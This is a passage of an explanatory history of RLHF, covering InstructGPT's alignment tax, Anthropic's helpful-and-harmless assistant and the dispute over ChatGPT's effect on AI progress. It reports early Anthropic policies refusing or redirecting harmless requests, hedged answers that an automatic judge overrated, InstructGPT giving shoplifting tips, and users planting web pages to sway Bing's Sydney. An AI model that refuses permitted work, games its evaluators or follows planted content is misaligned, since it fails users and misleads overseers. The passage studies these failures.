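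Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of tasks. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. They also suspect that the public datasets were not varied enough. The contractors' examples taught customers' tasks much more efficiently than the public datasets did, even without a reward model. A reward model has a further advantage because it can score stories and lists of ideas, which have no answer key.

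### Losses on standard tests

Training on customers' tasks made the model worse at some others. This was the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues wanted to remove, and it was clearest on four public tests. SQuAD v2 contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts in a passage. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. The fourth test is translation from French to English.

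Their solution was to continue some ordinary pretraining during reinforcement learning. They named the method PPO-ptx, and unless they state otherwise, "InstructGPT" refers to models trained in this way. Its objective adds one term to the usual reward:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(pretraining text).

The first average covers the policy's answers to customers' prompts, and π₀ is the supervised model the policy started from. The last term is GPT-3's original pretraining objective, weighted by γ. The team used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for each answer the policy generated. These examples doubled the training time.

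The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, on scales where 100 is perfect. "PPO" is the policy trained without the pretraining term.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
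| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the loss in seven of the eight rows. The final model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and, with examples in the prompt, matched it on SQuAD. Its translation scores remained 3 to 5 points below GPT-3's. The exception was DROP without examples, where the score fell by more than 14 points and the pretraining term restored only about 2. A model trained only to imitate the contractors scored almost as badly on this test, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause. With examples in the prompt, the final model came within 2 points of GPT-3 on DROP, so it seems to have kept most of the ability but used it only when shown the expected kind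 of answer.

Some scores rose, including those on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a given conclusion. With no examples in the prompt, the final model answered 67 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. The test has only 277 questions, but the gain was larger with examples, from 61 to 77 per cent.

The team also tried to preserve old abilities by strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to control how the model changes on other kinds of text. The pretraining examples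 cover a wide range of that text.

Even with the pretraining term, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when the team trained it for twice as long. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that pretraining text can bring back the behaviour that the feedback was meant to remove, and suggested filtering toxic material out of that text.

### Better than a model a hundred times the size?

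In the paper's best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

The low cost of the training makes the claim more striking. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and PPO-ptx took 60, and

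60 / 3,640 = 0.016, or about 1.6 per cent.

This figure excludes reward model training, experimental runs and the contractors' wages. Ouyang and colleagues say that all the training runs and data still cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but they give no total. The percentage was presumably higher for the smallest policy, because it trained alongside a reward model and a value function that were each more than four times its size.

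Labellers' preferences support the claim, but the standard tests do not. The next table gives scores with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuAD v2 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

On these tests, the small InstructGPT did about as well as the small GPT-3 it was trained from, and far worse than the large one. The team also tested the models on QuAC, another set of questions about passages, as well as RTE and tests of sentiment and pronoun reference. The large GPT-3 beat the small InstructGPT on all eight tests, with and without examples. Human feedback made a small model much better at giving people what they asked for, but didn't give it the knowledge or reading skill of a model a hundred times larger.

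Ouyang and colleagues argued that investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". Even on those tasks, the judges were contractors who had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. A contractor may well prefer a clear, relevant answer from the small model to a rambling one from the large model without noticing which model has more knowledge of the subject. But for a company selling access to a model, a result based on customers' own requests could matter more than a test score. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. These were updated versions, trained on the same feedback by a slightly different method, so the paper's figures are for similar but not identical models.

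OpenAI suggested in its announcement that the training "unlocks" abilities which GPT-3 already had but which were hard to bring out through prompting alone. It reasoned that fine-tuning had little capacity to teach new skills because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pretraining. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a small amount of well-chosen training can still change a model a great deal.

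Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, yet InstructGPT answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3 and often followed instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 listed three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. GPT-3 answered one question about the purpose of a list in a short program about half the time, so it had some of the ability but used it unreliably. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was.

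### Truthfulness and the marking of hedged answers

Making language models larger had not made them more truthful. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned popular errors from their training text more thoroughly. Lin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning with an objective other than imitating web text was more promising than making models larger.

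InstructGPT tested that suggestion, but the paper describes the result differently in two sections. The introduction states that InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative "about twice as often as GPT-3". The results section, citing human ratings, calls the improvements "small but significant" and adds that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

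The difference probably comes from how the answers were marked. The benchmark's automatic judge is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings. By its scores, the share of answers both truthful and informative rose from 25 per cent for the largest GPT-3 to 69 per cent for the largest InstructGPT. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the share rose only from 24 to 32 per cent. In February 2022, Evans, Lin and Hilton reviewed newer models on their own benchmark and had people rate a random sample of InstructGPT's answers. The human ratings were lower than the automatic judge's. InstructGPT tended to give long answers full of caveats. In the judge's training data, answers with caveats tended to be truthful and long answers usually mentioned something concrete, so the judge overrated InstructGPT's answers on both truthfulness and informativeness.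 In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thanked Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

The caveats, which a separate learned judge had scored favourably, came partly from the reward model. The team had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. As Evans and colleagues note, an answer of this kind can sound careful and still be false, because the factors it lists may not make the question hard to settle.

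Later models have done much better on these questions. On *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a revision with two answer choices per question, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to the human level.

### Harmful instructions

A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. To measure toxicity, the team gave the models the beginnings of sentences to complete and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic detector of rude or abusive text. They sometimes added an instruction to be respectful, or an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The average scores of the 175-billion-parameter models were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more toxic text:

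| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

GPT-3's toxicity score barely changed when the prompt asked for respectful text and rose moderately when it asked for offensive text. InstructGPT's score fell sharply with the first request and rose sharply with the second. Without either instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, so the reduction in toxicity that OpenAI reported depended on the prompt asking for respectful text. InstructGPT also did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

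This happened because the contractors who ranked the training answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so the reward model was unlikely to score a refusal highly. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote a list of unrelated questions, which were harmless because they didn't follow the instruction. InstructGPT offered practical suggestions, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually did what the user asked even when it could cause harm. They planned to train later models to refuse some requests, but warned that such models might also refuse innocent ones.

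## Anthropic's assistant, 2021 to 2022: a cost for small models, a gain for large ones

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, and it would advise a user on shoplifting. Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, was studying both problems at about the same time. Its researchers wanted an "aligned" assistant, which they defined as one that was helpful, honest and harmless. They applied the same methods to models of many sizes and found an alignment tax only in the small ones, which lost ability, while large models kept theirs or gained a little.

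### A prompt as a baseline

The work began with a much simpler method than RLHF. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, two researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant gives polite and accurate help. They put this text before the user's input, and the models continued it by answering as the assistant would. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models given this prompt often avoided harmful replies.

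A prompt of this length takes up memory and computing time at every use. The team therefore trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, a method it called context distillation. A model that can see the prompt supplies its probabilities for each next token, and training moves a model without the prompt towards the same probabilities:

loss = KL(p₀(text | prompt) ‖ p(text)).

Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations has a different effect from putting them in the prompt. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text.

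To measure the tax, the researchers ran the same tests with and without the prompt. They used seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. For the programming tests, they used versions trained further on Python code. In HumanEval, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and a program then tests the model's code. The team used QuixBugs in much the same way. The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores on both tests, apparently because it confused them, but noticeably raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

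On Lambada, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores by a similar small amount regardless of model size. Changes in spacing and punctuation affected the scores much more than the prompt did, so this drop is weak evidence about the models' ability.

The team also asked contractors to compare the prompted models in conversation. The contractors preferred the 13-billion-parameter model to the next smaller one in 66 per cent of comparisons, but preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one in only 55 per cent. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were so close, and thought that the contractors, who had simple instructions and a reason to work quickly, could no longer see the difference. This is a problem for RLHF too, because a reward model learns only the distinctions its labellers make.

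### Recognising the better answer

The same paper tested when a model learns more from comparisons than from examples. The imitation method trained a model on only the better answer of each pair, then ranked new answers by the probability the model assigned them. The preference method trained a model on both answers, using the same loss as a reward model. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked the better of two new answers higher.

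Preference modelling did much better than imitation on three datasets where quality was a matter of degree, and its lead often grew with the size of the model. These datasets were the Reddit summaries from the OpenAI project, the most plausible continuations in HellaSwag, and judgments of which of two situations was more pleasant. The two methods did about equally well on six other datasets where each answer was either right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests.

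The researchers' explanation is that a developer who relies on imitation must either discard all but the best examples or have the model copy mediocre ones, whereas training on comparisons also uses the worse answer. The code result is less certain because the imitation models had already seen a lot of Python, which made them hard to beat.

These experiments measured how well models rank answers, not how well they write them. The team expected the two abilities to go together, because a model that cannot recognise a good outcome will have trouble learning to produce one. The team also acknowledged that such findings could help developers improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety".

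Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers looked for free ones. They took about 8.3 million pairs from public sources, such as Stack Exchange answers with more and fewer votes and Wikipedia pages before and after an editor removed vandalism. Training a reward model on these pairs first reduced the number of human comparisons it needed later. With only 500 pairs in the final stage, the extra training helped models above about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. Labeling each text as good or bad also worked better than keeping the rankings, by about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. The researchers think this is because a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently.

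### Two sets of comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues then carried out the full procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held conversations with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with any task that involved text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful and chose the more harmful reply. The reward model then learned to prefer the other reply.

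The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. It largely let the workers decide what both words meant, and it checked how well they wrote instead of which replies they chose. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, compared with 77 per cent in OpenAI's Reddit project. The workers did not usually check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

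For reward models trained on helpfulness alone, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the model adds about 0.5. Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar gain from data but a much larger one, 1.8 points, from size. The value of a larger reward model therefore seems to vary a good deal from task to task.

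The training was simpler than OpenAI's. Bai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the models with the distilled prompt, without first training them to imitate example answers written by people. They also did not mix in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done to protect old abilities. Their KL penalty coefficient was only 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. At a divergence of 100, which their policies seldom reached, the penalty subtracted only 0.1 from the reward, and the team suspected that it was unnecessary.

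The team also tested for over-optimisation. It split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. The two reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one not used in training gave lower scores, probably because the comparisons contained few answers as good as those the policy was now writing. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation.

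To fill this gap, the researchers had crowdworkers compare replies from their latest policies, then used the new comparisons to train fresh reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. The choices became harder as the replies improved. The final reward model correctly predicted 74 per cent of choices between replies from the earliest models, but only 67 per cent between replies from the newest.

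In a controlled test, the team trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used comparisons from only the earliest models, and the other used a mixture from all stages of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so adding comparisons from later models helped even when the total amount of data stayed the same.

### Scores by model size

Bai and colleagues compared their policies with plain language models of the same sizes on seven standard tests: HellaSwag, Lambada, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), OpenBookQA and two ARC tests (school science questions), and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). They ran each test both with a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot) and with none (zero-shot). The table shows the direction of the changes on these tests and in the 2021 prompt experiments.

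| Method and test | Models below about 10B | 13B and 52B models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Python programming | Lower | Higher |
| Prompt, Lambada | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| RLHF, seven tests, zero-shot | Lower | Higher, except on TriviaQA |
| RLHF, seven tests, few-shot | Lower | About the same |
| RLHF, Python programming | Lower | Higher |

Bai and colleagues called the losses of the small models "severe" and the gains of the large ones "modest". They asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities, and wrote that for large models the answer seemed to be "an almost-categorical no" and that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training. They added that a team whose largest model had 2.7 billion parameters would have seen only the losses and might have expected them to persist in larger models. Studying some questions about alignment may therefore require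 models near the state of the art.

Size is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter policy, trained without pretraining text mixed in, lost almost 4 points on HellaSwag with no examples in the prompt, while Anthropic's much smaller models gained on the same test. The two teams also used different data, starting points and question formats, any of which might matter.

Three features of Anthropic's experiments may also have exaggerated the contrast between small and large models. Almost all the comparisons used to train the reward model involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so when it scored small policies' replies, the text was unlike its training data. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why the small models got worse. Small policies were also harder to train stably. And the multiple-choice questions listed the possible answers in the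 prompt, a format that helps large models and hurts small ones, which can make ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists no result in which the tax grew with model size, but most of the comparisons it lists, across all kinds of risk, cover only two to five sizes from one family of models. Later measurements of the tax are mixed. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) still found losses of general ability after training on preferences, while *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports equal or higher scores on every capability test in its comparison.

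### Programming and summaries

The programming result is more surprising because the human feedback contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues took models already given extra training on Python and put them through the ordinary RLHF training on conversations. The largest model then solved more HumanEval problems than before, whether it had one attempt at each problem or as many as a hundred. The gain remained after the team searched for the best sampling settings for both versions.

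However, the helpful-assistant prompt on its own did slightly better than RLHF. This prompt included a couple of programming examples, which also showed the model what kind of answer to give. When the researchers put faulty code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF version did no better than the original. They had hoped an aligned model would try to write correct code even then.

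Bai and colleagues also tested whether alignment training interferes with a specialised skill. They trained reward models on both OpenAI's summary comparisons and their own data, and the large ones predicted each kind of preference as accurately as models trained on that kind alone. One reward model can therefore judge both summaries and conversations, but the team did not test whether a policy trained on the mixture would write equally good summaries.

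### Where the bonus came from

Bai and colleagues give two explanations for the gain in large models. Earlier research had found that larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and forget less of what they already know, so a large model may be able to learn the behavior people prefer while keeping its old skills. Bai and colleagues also suggest that RLHF improves a model's general ability to follow instructions, which would help on tasks that the feedback never covered.

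Less forgetting can explain why large models escaped the tax, but not why their scores rose. The experiments did not measure forgetting directly, though one result suggests some occurred. When the team tested the Python models on answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, the RLHF versions were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones but worse at predicting the text, so they had lost some of their original skill at language modelling.

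Better instruction following is more consistent with the scores. The large models improved when the prompt contained only the question and stayed level when it also contained examples, as one would expect if the training had mainly taught them to recognize what kind of answer a question required. The prompt's success on HumanEval also supports this explanation. But the policies had started from models with a distilled version of the prompt, and the main comparison was with plain language models, so some of the gain on the seven tests may have come from the prompt rather than from the reward model.

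It is also unclear whether the helpfulness or the harmlessness comparisons caused the gain. The team trained some policies on helpfulness alone, but its charts of the seven tests show only policies trained on both. The helpfulness comparisons are the more likely cause, because following instructions is a large part of being helpful, while a model can be harmless by refusing to answer. If so, the gain is good evidence that training a model to be useful need not damage its abilities, but weaker evidence that training it to be safe does not damage them.

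### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Crowdworkers' judgments do show a loss of this second kind. When they judged helpfulness alone, they preferred policies trained only for helpfulness to policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the helpful-only policies were far easier to talk into harmful behaviour.

The conflict already appeared in the reward models. Bai and colleagues trained a series of them on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the proportion of helpfulness data from none to all. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. This means it had learned something close to the opposite of the other standard, since a model that had simply failed to learn that standard would have scored near chance. For example, the most informative answer to someone asking how to rob a bank is the most helpful one and also the most harmful.

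Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned both standards, and larger ones did so more easily. The team varied the emphasis by changing λ in

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent for the smallest reward model and by only 1.5 per cent for the largest. The researchers suggest that a reward model first identifies the kind of request and then applies the appropriate standard, and that larger models are better at distinguishing the two kinds.

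The policies were harder to balance. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. Workers had picked the more harmful reply in each pair, so the comparisons contained many examples of what to avoid but few very good responses to harmful requests. A policy could get a very high harmlessness score by saying it couldn't answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

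The team partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It proposed that future work ask workers to choose the best reply to a harmful request, so that a model could learn to explain what was wrong with the request or talk the user out of it. Part of the conflict therefore came from the data, and better data might remove it. Bai and colleagues expected some conflict to remain, and wrote that caution may reduce performance "on the margin".

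### Against professional writers

Finally, Bai and colleagues compared their models with professional writers, whom they hired to compose conversations between a person and an ideal assistant. They removed the writer's last reply from each conversation and had their models write a replacement. To avoid choosing an unusually good reply, they generated 17 and used the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's reply to the writer's about 57 per cent of the time (56 per cent in the detailed results), and the helpful-only model's reply 51 per cent of the time. The helpful-only model usually ranked higher of the two, and the team attributes the reversal to differences between the writers' prompts and the conversations that crowdworkers normally had.

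Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this. Many of the writers' prompts were easy, vague questions that suit a language model, and few resembled tasks people would really want help with. The researchers believed that their models still fell well short of a skilled human assistant, and they easily found questions the models got wrong. When one researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, the assistant answered that it was. When challenged, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

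A reader can spot that mistake at once, but others are harder to catch. When asked for the origin of the word "gaol", the assistant gave a fluent history with small errors that most people would miss without a reference book. The researchers noted that human comparisons no longer properly penalise errors this subtle, so training doesn't steer the policy away from them.

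## ChatGPT and the dispute over whether RLHF sped up AI

InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant had done well in human evaluations, but most of the public had never used either. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained in much the same way. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, published a defence of that work. Critics replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and that ChatGPT had set off a race to build more powerful AI. Both sides eventually estimated how many weeks ChatGPT had taken off the time until AGI (artificial general intelligence), usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

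### What OpenAI released

In its launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it used the same training methods, apart from small changes in how people supplied the data. Workers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue, and fine-tuned a model on both. For the reward model, workers ranked alternative versions of messages picked at random from their conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI repeated the whole process several times.

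The post reports no model size, number of comparisons or test against a version trained by imitation alone, so it does not show how much the reward model contributed. It does describe ChatGPT as wordy and prone to overusing certain phrases, familiar side effects that OpenAI blamed on over-optimisation and on workers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough.

ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in ways that had little to do with the reward model. It started from a stronger base, a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had trained this series on text and code. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT and co-wrote the 2022 study of over-optimisation, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview (published as *John Schulman*) that the base model was already good at language and code, and that his team soon found it could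 help with programming.

The chat format was also new. Schulman told Patel that the earlier task, completing a text in a helpful way, was poorly defined and confused both the model and the people labelling its outputs. Labellers had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. The chat format therefore probably improved the data used to train the reward model, so the effects of the format and the reward model are hard to separate.

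OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven quotes OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus as saying that the company had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance".

### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained that he had never expected RLHF to solve alignment by itself. He thought simple versions would run into trouble once people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI's actions. He wanted to work on remedies, but they also required a model to learn from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so he set out to show that it could work. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research's turn towards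 practical experiments, treats his public writings as the main arguments behind that turn.

Critics argued that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano answered that the method did not yet matter much commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious faults. He expected it to matter more in future, but argued that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that companies would have developed it anyway. He added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small.

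He also guessed that faster progress later would cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back. Without RLHF, people would underestimate language models for longer, and spending would rise more abruptly once they noticed what the models could do. He thought most of the valuable safety work would happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, so a few extra months early on would help little if they shortened that later period.

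### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant so soon after ChatGPT's success. He wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this effect to RLHF.

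Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely because commercially minded researchers would already have been working on anything so valuable. If ChatGPT's success did come mainly from RLHF, that reasoning was wrong and would be a poor guide to the side effects of other safety research.

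Christiano replied that three other factors mattered more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, had made it easy for anyone to try, and had released it when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

### How much the reward model contributed

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 allow a closer comparison than GPT-3 and ChatGPT do because, according to the commenters, they shared a GPT-3.5 base. OpenAI trained the first to imitate model outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and the second with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year noticed a large jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious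 one to text-davinci-003. Another had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in some small Turing tests, but found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

These are mostly impressions, and OpenAI warned in its documentation that it might have trained the models on different data. The comparison also leaves out part of what human feedback contributed, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings. The difference between the two models reflects only what a reward model and reinforcement learning added. Crediting RLHF with the ratings as well gives a larger estimate.

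Habryka doubted that imitation could have replaced the reward model. He thought it would have been much harder to write enough good examples, and to use them to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the main problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had probably written such examples anyway, that they gave finer control, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. But he accepted that supervised fine-tuning gave worse results. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to its supervised counterpart 73 per cent of the time, so "nearly as well" may overstate the case for imitation. The figure does not measure how many users a slightly worse chatbot would have lost.

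Schulman's later account partly supports each side. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," he said. He thought they could have come fairly close if they had access to GPT-3.5, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to fit, because the model may not have been able to produce them itself. Without reinforcement learning, a developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model trained on the results, a process he described as "a bit more like RL". So there was a substitute for the reward model, as Christiano had claimed, but it took more work than plain imitation and relied on one of RLHF's main advantages, learning from the model's own attempts.

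Schulman also mentioned an instruction-following model, presumably text-davinci-003, that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT. He said it would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat interface. It was good at writing and poetry but worse at factual accuracy and recognizing its limits. AIwire had reported that ChatGPT was built on text-davinci-003, but Schulman's description suggests that ChatGPT used a separate model.

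The methods used after pretraining, known together as post-training, continued to improve. Patel noted in 2024 that the latest GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the original's, and Schulman attributed most of the increase to post-training. On the usual Elo scale, the newer model would win

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64,

or 64 per cent of comparisons. Schulman listed better data and repeated rounds of deployment among the causes, so reward models deserve only part of the credit. Nathan Lambert, who has written a book on RLHF, is similarly broad in slides from 2026, which credit post-training with turning language models into a product that people "could actually use" every day.

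### Sydney as a natural experiment

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, became known for its hostile replies to users. Habryka saw it as a test of what happens without RLHF. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the next best method, supervised training on chat transcripts. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

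Sydney and ChatGPT are a poor test of what reward models do, because they also differed in other ways. Sydney could search the web, and some users tried to plant pages in its search results to influence its behaviour. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA, a Google chatbot, did not, although neither had used RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he was sceptical and offered a bet, expecting that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would be far worse than ChatGPT's.

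The comparison also depends on Gwern's guess, made from outside the company, about how the model was trained. Erratic behaviour is weak evidence that a model has had no RLHF. Schulman told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though OpenAI had used all the methods it had developed for its instruction-following models, which were then its main reinforcement learning project.

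Sydney drew attention to a benefit of RLHF that average scores can miss. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the terrible ones, since a single offensive reply can embarrass it. On this view, Christiano could be right that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002 on ordinary tasks, and Habryka could also be right that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial use. Another commenter noted that the worst answers matter much less to someone who generates five answers and picks the best.

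### Would somebody else have built it?

Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, the early researchers sped up AI only to the extent that others would have taken longer to develop RLHF. Habryka argued that others had been slow, since no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half he counted between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The interval was in fact nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He did not count Anthropic as independent evidence because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

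His claim overlooked DeepMind. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot also trained on human feedback, and had decided against releasing it for security reasons. DeepMind had worked on the original 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort to fine-tune language models, later moved to DeepMind, so Sparrow's development was not clearly independent. Still, a second large company had the technique before ChatGPT came out but was unwilling to release a chatbot. As late as May 2023, Huyen (2023) wrote that hardly anyone in the industry used RLHF apart from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

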